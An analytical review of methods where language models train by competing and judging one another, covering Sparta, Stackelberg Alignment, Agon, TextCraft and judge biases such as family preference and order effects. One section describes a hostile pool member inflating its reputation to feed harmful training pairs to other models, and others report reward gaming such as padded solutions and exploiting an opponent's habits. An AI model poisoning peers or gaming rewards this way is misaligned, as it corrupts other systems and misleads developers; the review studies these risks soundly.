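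The large gains are on Alpaca and COM², where Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grades the answers. On the other ten tests, Sparta's average lead over the best alternative is only about 1.4%. The true gain on Alpaca is hard to judge for two reasons. First, one of the ten contestants had trained on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the pool may have picked up a style that a related grader scores highly. Second, Jiang and colleagues found that when two answers reached the same conclusion, the peers consistently gave the shorter one a lower score. They think this pushes models towards more complete answers, but it could just as well teach padding.

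One of the paper's showcase pairs illustrates the problem. A MedQA question describes a healthy, breast-fed, five-day-old boy who has had all the standard hospital treatment, and asks which condition he risks without a supplement. Both competing models choose iron-deficiency anaemia. The right option is almost certainly rickets, because breast milk contains little vitamin D, while a full-term baby's iron stores last for months. The peer models judged the longer argument for anaemia to be better, and every model in the pool then trained to favour it. The paper presents that answer as the more accurate of the two.

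The scores are also those of the best model in the pool, not a typical one. For each test, Jiang and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose among 80 saved models, ten from each of the eight rounds. This selection doesn't directly inflate the test score, but it gives Sparta far more candidates than the ten available before the contest. On GSM8K and two of the Normad subsets, a model fine-tuned on conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, overtook the initial leader and finished best.

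In another experiment, the pool trained on one difficulty level of MATH and was tested on the other two. Sparta outperformed the four other methods after training on medium or hard problems, but did worse than two of them after training on easy ones.

Overlapping teams later tested Sparta on different pools. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran it on two pools of three models in *MoCo*, a software library for combining models. In the pool of specialised models, Sparta scored higher than the best single model in mathematics (.859 against .774) and code (.789 against .553), but lower in question answering (.562 against .588) and safety (.551 against .586). In the pool of general models from three developers, it improved on the best single model in all six areas, though by only .009 in mathematics. Three other ways of combining the general models had higher average scores, but they run several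 models for each answer, whereas Sparta leaves the user with one model.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, compared 14 methods on a pool of 32 models from academic labs, and Sparta ranked in the top three. The other two, Model Swarms and Multiagent Finetuning, also change the models' weights. Methods that only route prompts or pass answers between models did worse. Training the pool therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show whether the training has to involve battles.

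### What the reputation scores measure

Reputation determines how much each judge's vote counts, so it should track something like competence, but it does so only weakly. Jiang and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.21 between a model's reputation and its performance across the twelve tests. If treated as a single correlation, that would mean reputation accounts for about 4% of the differences in performance. The correlation was higher on a few tests, including Knowledge Crosswords (0.52) and hard MATH problems (0.50), so it must have been near zero or negative on some others. Each test included only ten models, so even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance.

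Ten fine-tunes of one base model are hard to rank. Reputation could also be useful without matching test scores, if the models that win battles are better at judging than at taking tests, but the experiments don't measure how well each model judges. The permanent cuts are harder to defend, because the lowest-ranked model loses its whole vote after a single round.

Yet Sparta's scores fell when Jiang and colleagues switched off the reputation updates, from 7.12 to 6.17 on Alpaca and from .813 to .765 on GSM8K, which is below the best model before the contest. The choice of similar opponents and the cuts to low-ranked judges presumably depend on the updates too, so the test doesn't isolate the weighting of votes. Removing only the cuts lowered the GSM8K score to .781, and removing only the preference for similar opponents lowered it to .804. Choosing opponents with no randomness gave the lowest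 Alpaca score, 6.04.

It is odd that a score so loosely tied to ability matters this much. These figures come without error margins, and Luo and colleagues' two sets of results for Arena Learning showed how much ratings can vary between versions of one experiment. The MoCo tests also suggest that weighting is not essential. With three models in the pool, each battle has only one judge, and a weighted average of one score is just that score. Reputation therefore could not have changed any verdict, yet Feng and colleagues still found some of the largest gains reported for Sparta.

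### A varied pool helps, then grows less varied

There is better evidence that the pool should contain different models. Jiang and colleagues kept the pool at ten models, always including the best starting model, and varied the number of distinct models from one to two, five and ten, filling the pool with equal numbers of copies of each. Scores rose with each step, and ten distinct models beat ten copies of one model by 18.5% on average across Alpaca, COM² and MedQA. The number of judges and battles stayed the same, so extra computation can't explain the difference. Gemini graded two of the three tests, so the earlier caution about its preferences applies here too.

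Part of the benefit probably comes from clearer contrasts between winning and losing answers, since DPO learns little from pairs that are nearly identical. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two answers in a pair had an average similarity in meaning of .710 in Sparta and .925 in Self-Rewarding.

Larger pools also did better. Going from three models to ten raised the score by 19% on Alpaca, 33% on COM² and 6% on MedQA. But it also raised the number of judges per battle from one to eight, so this test doesn't separate the effect of more contestants from that of more judges.

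Different origins may matter more than different answers. In the study of academic models, Feng and colleagues ran four methods other than Sparta on pools of eight models. Eight distinct models beat eight copies by 14.5%. When they instead ranked random pools by how much the models' answers to open questions differed, the most varied pool beat the least varied by only 3.8%.

Sparta gradually uses up the variety it depends on. Jiang and colleagues had the ten models answer the same instructions after the first round and again after the last, and measured how far apart the answers were. Their main measure of meaning converts each answer into a vector and takes one minus the cosine similarity between two vectors, so 0 means that the answers point the same way. For comparison, they drew ten answers from a single model trained by each of two other methods:

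| Distance in meaning between ten answers | After first round | After last round |
|---|---|---|
| Sparta, ten models | .178 | .142 |
| Self-Rewarding, one model | .129 | .134 |
| Meta-Rewarding, one model | .120 | .122 |

The distance in meaning between Sparta's answers fell by a fifth in eight rounds, while test performance rose. Its answers remained the most varied, as the paper stresses, but its lead over Self-Rewarding shrank from .049 to .008. By the end, answers from ten separately fine-tuned models differed in meaning hardly more than ten samples from one model. Differences in wording fell less. Gemini's rating of the variety, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose slightly from 6.12 to 6.42, so a developer who relied on a model's rating would have missed the decline.

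This convergence is to be expected, because all ten models train on the same pairs and so move towards the same winning answers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and conclude that the improvements may not continue indefinitely. They measured variety between models, so the figures don't show whether each model also became more repetitive on its own.

### Stackelberg Alignment: choosing the prompts

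As the models in a pool improve and converge, more of their battles become uninformative, because all the models may answer a prompt well or all may still fail it. Sparta draws prompts at random, so it still runs these battles. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) added a program that learns which prompts are worth using in battles.

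In economics, a Stackelberg game has a leader who commits to a move before the followers respond. Here the leader is the program that picks prompts, and the followers are the models. The program chooses prompts with EXP3, a bandit algorithm, which is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Unlike many bandit algorithms, EXP3 doesn't require each option's average payoff to stay fixed, so it suits prompts that become more or less useful as the models change.

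Each of the $K$ prompts has a weight $w_k$, and the leader draws prompt $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.2$ and $K = 64$, so an even share is about 1.6%, and each prompt's chance is at least a fifth of that, or about 0.3%.

After a battle, the prompt earns a reward between 0 and 1 with two parts. The smaller part, with 30% of the weight, favours difficulty. On the judges' scale of 1 to 10, an answer with score $s$ contributes $(10-s)/7$ if $s$ is at least 3, and nothing if it is lower, since a prompt that defeats everyone has little to teach. The other 70% depends on the gap between the two answers:

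$$r_{\text{gap}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(g - g^*)^2}{2 \times 0.15^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the difference in scores divided by 9, and $g^*$ is a target that falls from 0.6 to 0.15 over the eight rounds. In points, the leader looks for wins by about 5.4 at first and about 1.4 at the end.

Suppose two answers score 7 and 5. The difficulty part averages 0.57. Under the opening target the two-point gap is far too small and earns 0.04, for a total reward of 0.20. Under the final target the same gap earns 0.89, and the total is 0.79. The leader then updates the prompt's weight:

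$$\log w_k \leftarrow \log w_k + \frac{r_k}{K\,p_k}$$

Dividing by $p_k$ gives a rarely drawn prompt a bigger boost when it does come up, to make up for its fewer chances.

Hahn and colleagues describe the result as a focus on prompts where the models still disagree, but the formula fits that description less well late in training. Under the final target, a tie scores 0.61 for its gap and a five-point win scores 0.03, even though DPO can't learn anything from a tie. Ties are common, making up about 41% of the MATH battles in one pool.

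The two methods also choose opponents differently. Sparta tends to pair models with similar reputations throughout, while Stackelberg Alignment begins with lopsided battles, which give a clear training signal, and moves towards even ones. Hahn and colleagues tested the reverse order on MATH, where it scored .878 against .865 for their default, although it ran for two rounds instead of eight. The difference is within the margin of error, so the order of opponents may not matter much.

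Stackelberg Alignment takes its judging and reputation formula from Sparta, but it can train models in two ways. One is DPO on the pairs, with ties left out, and the other is GRPO, with four answers per prompt and the peers' scores as the reward. In the GRPO version, the opponent's answer doesn't affect the reward. The battles determine which prompts a model trains on, and rivals otherwise serve only as judges, so this version is closer to reinforcement learning with a panel of peers than to learning from winners. It also sets the drift penalty to zero, which removes the usual guard against a collapse in variety.

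### How much the choice of prompts added

The experiments use three pools. One has nine models, six of them built on or related to Qwen2.5 and the others from three more families. Another has eight models from academic research projects. The last has four general models of 2024 to 2026: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Phi-4. Hahn and colleagues report average scores over 12 benchmarks in science, reasoning, code, instruction following and knowledge:

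| Pool | Sparta | Stackelberg with DPO | Stackelberg with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine specialised models | .524 | .548 | .563 |
| Eight academic models | .533 | .540 | .544 |
| Four general models | .579 | .576 | .609 |

The GRPO version has the highest average in every pool, 2% to 7% above Sparta's. But it differs from Sparta in both prompts and training method, and the paper has no GRPO run with randomly drawn prompts. The DPO column is a fairer test of prompt selection, because Sparta was rerun with the same schedule of opponents and the same reputation system, and differed mainly in drawing its prompts evenly. With chosen prompts, the DPO average was .024 and .007 higher than Sparta's in two pools and .003 lower in the third.

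The DPO version loses to Sparta in the third pool almost entirely because of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following scored by a reward model, where it got 4.1 and Sparta got 7.1. Without AlpacaEval, the DPO version leads by about .02 in all three pools, which is decent evidence that the choice of prompts helps a little. However, several of the benchmarks are small. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 99 test items here, so its scores have a 95% confidence interval of about ten percentage points either way.

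It is less clear that the gain comes from the leader learning which prompts are useful. On MATH in the first pool, the prompt weights stayed nearly even until the fifth round, and by the end the five most favoured prompts had only 1.6 times an even share. The run had 512 battles, or eight per prompt on average, which is little data for a bandit. Still, EXP3, a simple rule, picked prompts better than a language model did. In a pilot where Gemini picked them, the DPO version scored 1.7 on AlpacaEval and .263 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 8.1 and .364 with EXP3.

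Hahn and colleagues also credit reputation-weighted judging, but they report no ablation that removes it. When they tested pool size on MATH, pools of four, six and eight models scored .875, .880 and .865, so performance didn't rise steadily with pool size as it had in the Sparta experiments.

The main results don't report how the best model in each pool scored before training. A separate test on the academic pool does so for three benchmarks, and it shows almost no gain from the contest. Training on MATH prompts raised the MATH score from .863 to .865. On two coding tests, training on HumanEval prompts left the HumanEval score at .790, and the MBPP score fell from .639 to .632. The main results give higher scores for MATH and HumanEval, .884 and .816, so the gain over the best untrained model on those two benchmarks is between zero and two or three percentage points.

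In the same test, a model trained on mathematics prompts reportedly rose to .963 on MBPP, where no method in the main results scores above .691, even with the newer general models. Hahn and colleagues take this as evidence that mathematical training transfers to code. A scoring error seems more likely, since a model trained on HumanEval prompts improved almost as much on MBPP but showed no such jump on HumanEval itself.

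### Whether the Stackelberg pool stayed varied

Hahn and colleagues say that their pool stayed diverse throughout training. They measured answer length and type-token ratio (the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words) on MATH in the academic pool. Both stayed roughly stable over eight rounds.

These measures would catch a model that had started to repeat itself or to write ever shorter answers. They can't detect the kind of loss that Sparta showed, because neither compares what different models wrote. Eight models could give the same solution in the same words and still each have a normal type-token ratio. Mathematics is also a poor subject for detecting this loss, since correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble each other. To compare the two systems, someone would have to repeat Sparta's measurement of distance in meaning on open-ended instructions.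 Hahn and colleagues list as a limitation that productive disagreement narrows as the models improve, and they suggest adding new prompts or models.

### A biased or hostile member

When the models in a pool judge each other, one model can influence the training of the rest. Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased model could gain reputation, perhaps by fitting particular patterns in the data, and that the contest could then spread or amplify its bias. Hahn and colleagues consider a deliberate attack, in which someone who controls one model raises its reputation, skews the verdicts and feeds harmful pairs into the training of all the others. They think reputation weights give partial protection, because a judge with a poor record counts for less, but are not a formal defence. The weights would give the hostile model more influence if it were also good at winning battles.

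Experiments on related systems suggest that the harm from malicious models depends on how a system uses its pool. With two malicious models in a pool of eight, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 73% in a system that sends each prompt to one model, because it sent most prompts to a malicious one. Methods that combine the whole pool showed no comparable drop. Sparta combines the pool when it judges, but its permanent cuts concentrate the vote in fewer models each round, and every model trains on those few models' preferences.

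## Agon and TextCraft: contests settled by a checkable result

Some contests don't need a model as judge, because a program can check who won. In Sparta's battle over the breast-fed newborn, a program with the answer key would have rejected both diagnoses of anaemia, so neither answer would have won.

Two systems from 2026 rely on checks of this kind. Agon, from July, trains two models on problems with known answers. TextCraft, from November, is a strategy game whose rules decide the winner. Both differ from winner-only distillation in what the model learns. Agon changes a model's weights through reinforcement learning on answers that the model wrote itself. TextCraft adds written advice to the model's prompt without changing its weights.

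### How Agon rewards a model for beating its rival

Reinforcement learning with an answer key usually scores only the final answer, so a model can raise its score by packing more attempts into one long solution. In *Agon*, Beliaev (2026) trained a small model this way with ordinary GRPO. Its solutions grew from 6,100 to 8,100 tokens (words or parts of words), while its accuracy rose by only seven percentage points. The Agon method adds a second model, which reads the first one's work and tries to do better.

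Both contestants start from the same base model, in most experiments Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. The base stays fixed, and each contestant trains its own adapter, a set of extra weights about 2% of the base's size. A training step works like this:

1. One contestant, the drafter, writes eight solutions to a problem. A checker compares the final answers with the known one, and the drafter trains on the results with ordinary GRPO.
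2. The other contestant, the challenger, attempts the same problem eight times. Before each attempt it reads the summary from a different one of the drafter's solutions, without the long reasoning that came before it. The system also removes the final answer, although the summary often gives it away. The prompt warns that the rival's attempt may be wrong.
3. The checker marks the challenger's answers, and the challenger trains with GRPO. The two then swap roles for the next step.

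Beliaev compares two rewards for the challenger. Let $c(b)$ be 1 if the challenger's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $c(a)$ be the same for the draft it read. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{coop}} = 2\,c(b), \qquad R_{\text{adv}} = 2\,c(b) + c(b)\,\big(1 - c(a)\big).$$

Under the cooperative reward, a correct answer earns 2 whatever the rival did. Under the adversarial reward, it earns 2 if the rival was right and 3 if the rival was wrong.

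Suppose the challenger makes four attempts, two after correct drafts and then two after wrong ones. In each pair, the first attempt is right and the second is wrong. The cooperative rewards are 2, 0, 2 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The adversarial rewards are 2, 0, 3 and 0, with advantages of +0.58, −0.96, +1.35 and −0.96, so adversarial training most strongly reinforces the correct answer that followed a rival's wrong draft.

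The bonus changes the advantages only if the drafts differ. If all four were wrong, the rewards would be 3, 0, 3 and 0, and the advantages would be the same as under the cooperative reward.

In Beliaev's formulas, the drafter loses nothing when the challenger beats it, and the challenger's reward depends only on which final answers were right. Nothing in the reward scores the reasoning itself, so the formulas don't really support Beliaev's description of the two models as each other's graders. The rival's failure mainly shows that an attempt was difficult, because a wrong draft is harder to work from than a right one. Beliaev acknowledges that the bonus may only give difficult cases more weight, and that the experiments can't separate this effect from competition.

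### What the Agon experiments found

The main experiment used 3,000 hard mathematics problems for training and another 300 for testing:

| Method | Passes per answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 1 | 23 |
| One model trained with GRPO | 1 | 30 |
| The same model revising its own answer | 2 | 35 |
| One model trained to revise its own drafts | 2 | 32 |
| Two untrained copies, one revising the other's answer | 2 | 34 |
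| Pair trained with the cooperative reward | 2 | 46 |
| Pair trained with the adversarial reward | 2 | 61 |

An Agon pair answers in two passes, with one model drafting and the other responding. Its 61% score is therefore more fairly compared with the 35% of a GRPO model that revises its own answer than with the 30% in the headline comparison. The cooperative version accounts for 11 points of the resulting 26-point gain, and the bonus for beating the rival adds the other 15. All the trained methods generated the same number of solutions per training problem, so extra training samples don't explain the gain.

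The drafter's performance on its own matters more to a developer who wants one better model. After adversarial training, the drafter alone solved 46% of the problems in a single pass, 16 points more than the GRPO model, even though it had written only about a quarter as many unaided solutions during training. This is good evidence that training in a pair can improve a single contestant. But Beliaev didn't test a drafter from the cooperative version on its own, so it's unclear how much of the 16 points came from the bonus.

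The gain over single-pass GRPO shrank as the model grew, from 31 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 24 at 1.7 billion and 12 at 4 billion. On programming problems, where the checker runs each program on a set of tests, GRPO scored 24%, the cooperative pair 29% and the adversarial pair 34%. With 300 test problems, a five-point difference could be due to chance.

Beliaev also lists some serious limitations. Both contestants start from the same base model, differing only by a little random noise in one adapter. A rival is supposed to help because the two have different blind spots, but Beliaev calls this a hypothesis and didn't measure how far they diverged. Pairs from different model families remain untested. Each result comes from a single training run, and Beliaev used scores on the test problems to choose which model should draft. The 15-point effect of the bonus is well outside the sampling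 error for 300 problems (about ±5.5 points), but nobody knows how much it would vary between runs.

A checker prevents a shared error from winning, but it can't supply the right answer. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, and Agon drops the group. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training models from different families together. In one of its methods, a model that fails a problem trains on a peer's correct answer, alongside its usual GRPO training. This is similar to winner-only distillation, but the winning answer has passed a check and the model imitates it only where its own attempts failed. Under the conditions they tested, Liu and colleagues judged this a better trade-off than adding all the peers' answers to the training data or sharing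 only their scores.

### TextCraft: lessons from won and lost games

TextCraft is a game in which two models each run an economy and an army on a partly hidden map, and a player wins by destroying the other's command centres. In *TEXTCRAFT*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) first ran a tournament of 18 models and then tried to teach the game to two of the weaker ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

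The student model plays a few games against simple scripted bots. The teacher, a stronger model called GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the records of all the student's games so far and writes a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice, which goes into the student's prompt for later games. The teacher rewrites the handbook from scratch after each batch of games.

The three basic unit types form a cycle. Marauders do extra damage to soldiers, soldiers to strikers, and strikers to marauders. The right army therefore depends on what the opponent builds, which varies by bot. The Defensive bot builds only soldiers and the Economy bot only marauders.

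Artiles and colleagues compared five training regimes: each of the four bots alone, and a mixture of all four. Every batch had four games. After three and six batches, they froze the handbook and had the student play 80 games against eight language models on five maps. The table shows wins out of 80:

| Training opponent | Haiku, 3 batches | Haiku, 6 batches | Luna, 3 batches | Luna, 6 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
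| Random bot | 11 | 4 | 34 | 19 |
| Defensive bot | 20 | 28 | 58 | 63 |
| Economy bot | 12 | 24 | 32 | 23 |
| Rush bot | 24 | 8 | 63 | 44 |
| Mixture | 22 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The counter-strategy in the handbook depended on the training opponent. Against the soldier-only Defensive bot, Luna's teacher learned to recommend marauders, which worked well later because marauders also beat the soldiers that many language models tend to build. Against the Economy bot, the teacher recommended strikers. Luna lost its first four training games against that bot and won the next twenty, but then won only 23 of the 80 evaluation games. It was still building almost only strikers, and 83% of its hits on the basic unit types came in unfavourable matchups.

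Luna would probably have done about as well without the Economy-bot handbook, which came from twenty straight wins. It had played four of the eight evaluation models in the tournament, on the same maps and with no handbook, and won 17 of 40 games. Against the same four, it won 13 of 40 with the Economy-bot handbook and 35 of 40 with the Defensive-bot one.

Against the Rush bot, Luna won every training game from the second batch on, so new games gave the teacher no failures to learn from. Between the third and sixth batches, the handbook's limit on workers rose from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24, marauders fell from 66% to 37% of Luna's army, and Luna's evaluation wins dropped from 63 to 44. The game engine records that Luna won, but the teacher has to work out why, and no program checks its explanation.

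Training on the mixture produced a more flexible handbook, with instructions to scout first and then choose an army. Luna won 50 games with it after three batches and 50 after six, fewer than with the best single-bot handbook but far more than with the worst. The mixture is probably the best choice for a developer who doesn't know which opponents the model will meet.

Each student was trained only once under each regime, and Haiku's results follow a different pattern. Haiku won 24 games with the Economy-bot handbook, nearly as many as the 28 it won with the Defensive-bot handbook. The evidence that some lessons transfer much better than others therefore comes mostly from Luna's results.

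The evidence that the games themselves matter is stronger. Artiles and colleagues had the same teacher write a handbook from the rules alone, and Haiku lost all ten games against Claude Sonnet 5 with it. With seven handbooks based on games against the mixture, Haiku won 35 of 70 games.

### Whether better opponents solve the problem

Self-play is a common remedy for overfitting to a fixed opponent. The model plays against itself, so its opponent improves along with it. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the results of such games to train the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, while training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

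A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, but gained less on other tests. Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the model had learned to exploit Gemini's habits. The smaller gains on other tests are better evidence of this, because a model that was improving in general would also win more often against Gemini.

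Opponents can also be too weak or too strong. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model against opponents ranging from random players to strong search programs. Games against very weak or very strong opponents were repetitive and gave the model fewer distinct moves to learn from, and self-play worked best.

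But self-play can also prepare a model for too narrow a set of opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained small networks, not language models, to play a card game. Two of its training recipes differed only in whether at least 40% of games had to be against fixed outside opponents. Language models scored 7.3% against agents trained with that requirement and 14.8% against agents trained without it. However, the agents' average rank in a playoff among 20 trained agents was worse with the requirement, at 17.7 rather than 14.0. The requirement seems to have helped the agents against outsiders but hurt them against other trained agents, though each recipe had only one random seed.

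Adding opponents over time may broaden what is learned but reduce variety. In Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model rewrites small programs that fight inside a simulated computer. Programs developed against a single opponent each beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all the earlier ones, the programs became more general, but those from separate runs behaved more and more alike. The simulator decided every battle, so a judge's preferences cannot explain this similarity.

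### When the check runs out

Most of what people ask chatbots has no correct answer to check a response against. A program can't verify which of two explanations of why the sea is salty would suit a ten-year-old better. Even a factual check wouldn't show whether the child could follow the explanation.

Checks can fail to distinguish between attempts in mathematics and programming too. When a model gets every attempt at a problem right, the answer key gives them all the same score, even if some of the reasoning is much better. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends such groups of attempts to a judge system that compares their reasoning head-to-head. This method beat training on the answer key alone by 7.6% on average across competition mathematics and coding tests, but part of the reward again depends on a judge's preferences.

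## How the choice of judge changes who wins

When no program can check an answer, a judge decides who wins, and different judges often pick different winners. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of battles. A judge that consistently favors one contestant does more harm, because the target model then learns from that contestant more often than the quality of its answers justifies.

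One possible source of such help is *family preference*, a judge's tendency to favour models of its own family more than their answers merit. A family is a developer's line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Organisers can easily stop a model from judging its own answers, but keeping related models out of the contest is harder because many systems draw judges and contestants from the same few families.

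### Measuring family preference

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. One model from each family competed and another judged. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of contestants on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Judges therefore never scored their own answers, but they did score those of another model from their own family.

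For each pair of answers, the researchers averaged the two verdicts. A contestant got 1 for winning in both orders, 0 for losing in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. Its support from a judge is its average score over all prompts and opponents.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can mislead as a test of favouritism, because the contestants differ in strength. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62% and the other three an average of 46%, but Qwen was the strongest contestant, so a fair judge would also have put it ahead. The Yi judge looks fair because it gave Yi about as much as it gave the others, but Yi was the weakest contestant and the other judges rated it much lower.

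A little algebra shows the problem. The support that judge $j$ gives contestant $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the contestant's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. Strengths sum to zero over the contestants, and the judge-specific terms sum to zero for each judge and each contestant. For family $f$, comparing contestants under one judge gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, so strength counts as much as bias. Awuni and colleagues instead hold the contestant fixed and compare judges, which gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. The strength term drops out.

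| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Average from the other three judges (%) | Corrected lift (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |

The obvious measure of how much judges favour models from their own family had a correlation of 0.95 with the contestants' ability. By the corrected measure, Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally. The average lift is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

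The researchers also checked whether judges were better at recognising quality in answers from models in their own family. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. On the 248 of these with usable data from every judge, sharing a family with the judge raised a contestant's odds of winning by about 45%. If quality explained this effect, controlling for the human verdict should have shrunk it, but it barely changed (the coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382). The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, so the check could miss small differences in quality.

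Familiarity may be part of the explanation. On average, the judges assigned tokens in a relative's answer about twice the probability of tokens in an answer from another family. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since shared training data could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. Judges also tend to favour unrelated models that behave like them.

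These four families date from 2024, and the evidence on others is mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave their own families higher scores, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as annotators, and each favored its own family on only some traits. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lift was 3.8 points for a Gemma judge, 2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge.

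*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently favor their own model families as judges. On one measure, each rated its own family five or six points higher than the other judge did, but on another, the GPT judge rated GPT ten points lower than the Gemini judge did. A boost of a few points for a judge's own family seems common but not universal, so developers need to measure it for the judge they plan to use.

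### Order effects

In the same experiment, the order of the answers mattered far more than model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. It changed least often with Qwen as the judge (42.1%), followed by Llama (47.3%), Yi (53.4%) and Gemma (78.8%).

Uncertainty alone can't make a judge reverse itself more than 50% of the time when the two answers are swapped. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, independently, it reverses itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$ each time reverses itself with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. Gemma's rate corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

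Newer judges are also swayed by the order of the answers, though not always in the same direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly leaned at all. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of news articles, all cut to about the same relative length. Reversal rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could switch their preference from the first summary to the second.

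Scoring one answer at a time may not avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a scoring guide changes the scores, and that even the least biased judge tested changed its top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and counting the pair as a tie if the verdict changes, cancels a pure preference for one position. It also doubles the number of judgments and discards any information in the changed verdicts. A judge that slightly and correctly favors one answer may still change its verdict when the order is swapped, and the pair is then recorded as a tie.

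Allowing the judge to declare a tie has a similar drawback. When Zarei and colleagues let judges declare ties and had them write an analysis before each verdict, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, versus 37% to 73% with the analysis alone. Most of the gain in consistency came from consistent ties, which direct preference optimization (DPO) cannot learn from.

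### What a few points do to the training data

Suppose two contestants answer 10,000 prompts equally well, and judges from other families would split the wins evenly. A judge related to one of them, with a lift of 6.7 points, would choose about 5,670 of its relative's answers and 4,330 of the rival's. (The other judges have favourites of their own, which widens the difference. Contestants in the experiment got 55.1% on average from a judge of their own family, so compared with a neutral judge the split would be closer to 5,510 against 4,490.)

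The totals of 5,670 and 4,330 count each reversed battle as half a win for each side. A developer can get the same totals on average by choosing the winner of each reversed battle at random, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does when it selects among candidate solutions.

Discarding reversed battles makes the imbalance worse. If 55.4% of 10,000 battles reverse, 4,460 remain. The judge's relative keeps its whole lead of 1,340 wins, because the reversed battles contributed nothing to it. It therefore wins about 2,900 battles to 1,560, and supplies 65% of the winning answers instead of 57%. Awuni and colleagues measured a lift of 21.1 points on the consistent pairs in their data, partly because Qwen contributed many more consistent verdicts than Gemma. They warn against reading that figure as the true size of the preference, but it describes the data that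 this filter would leave. The lead could grow over several rounds, as the target starts to write like the favoured contestant.

The outcome of a contest can depend on which models are on the judging panel. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced panel, which had a judge from each of the four model families. When one judge shared a family with one of the contestants, 18.5% of outcomes changed. Favouritism can't explain all of these changes, because just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because of order effects.

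### Preference leakage: when the judge is related to the teacher

The choice of judge can also distort the test after training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

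Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right],$$

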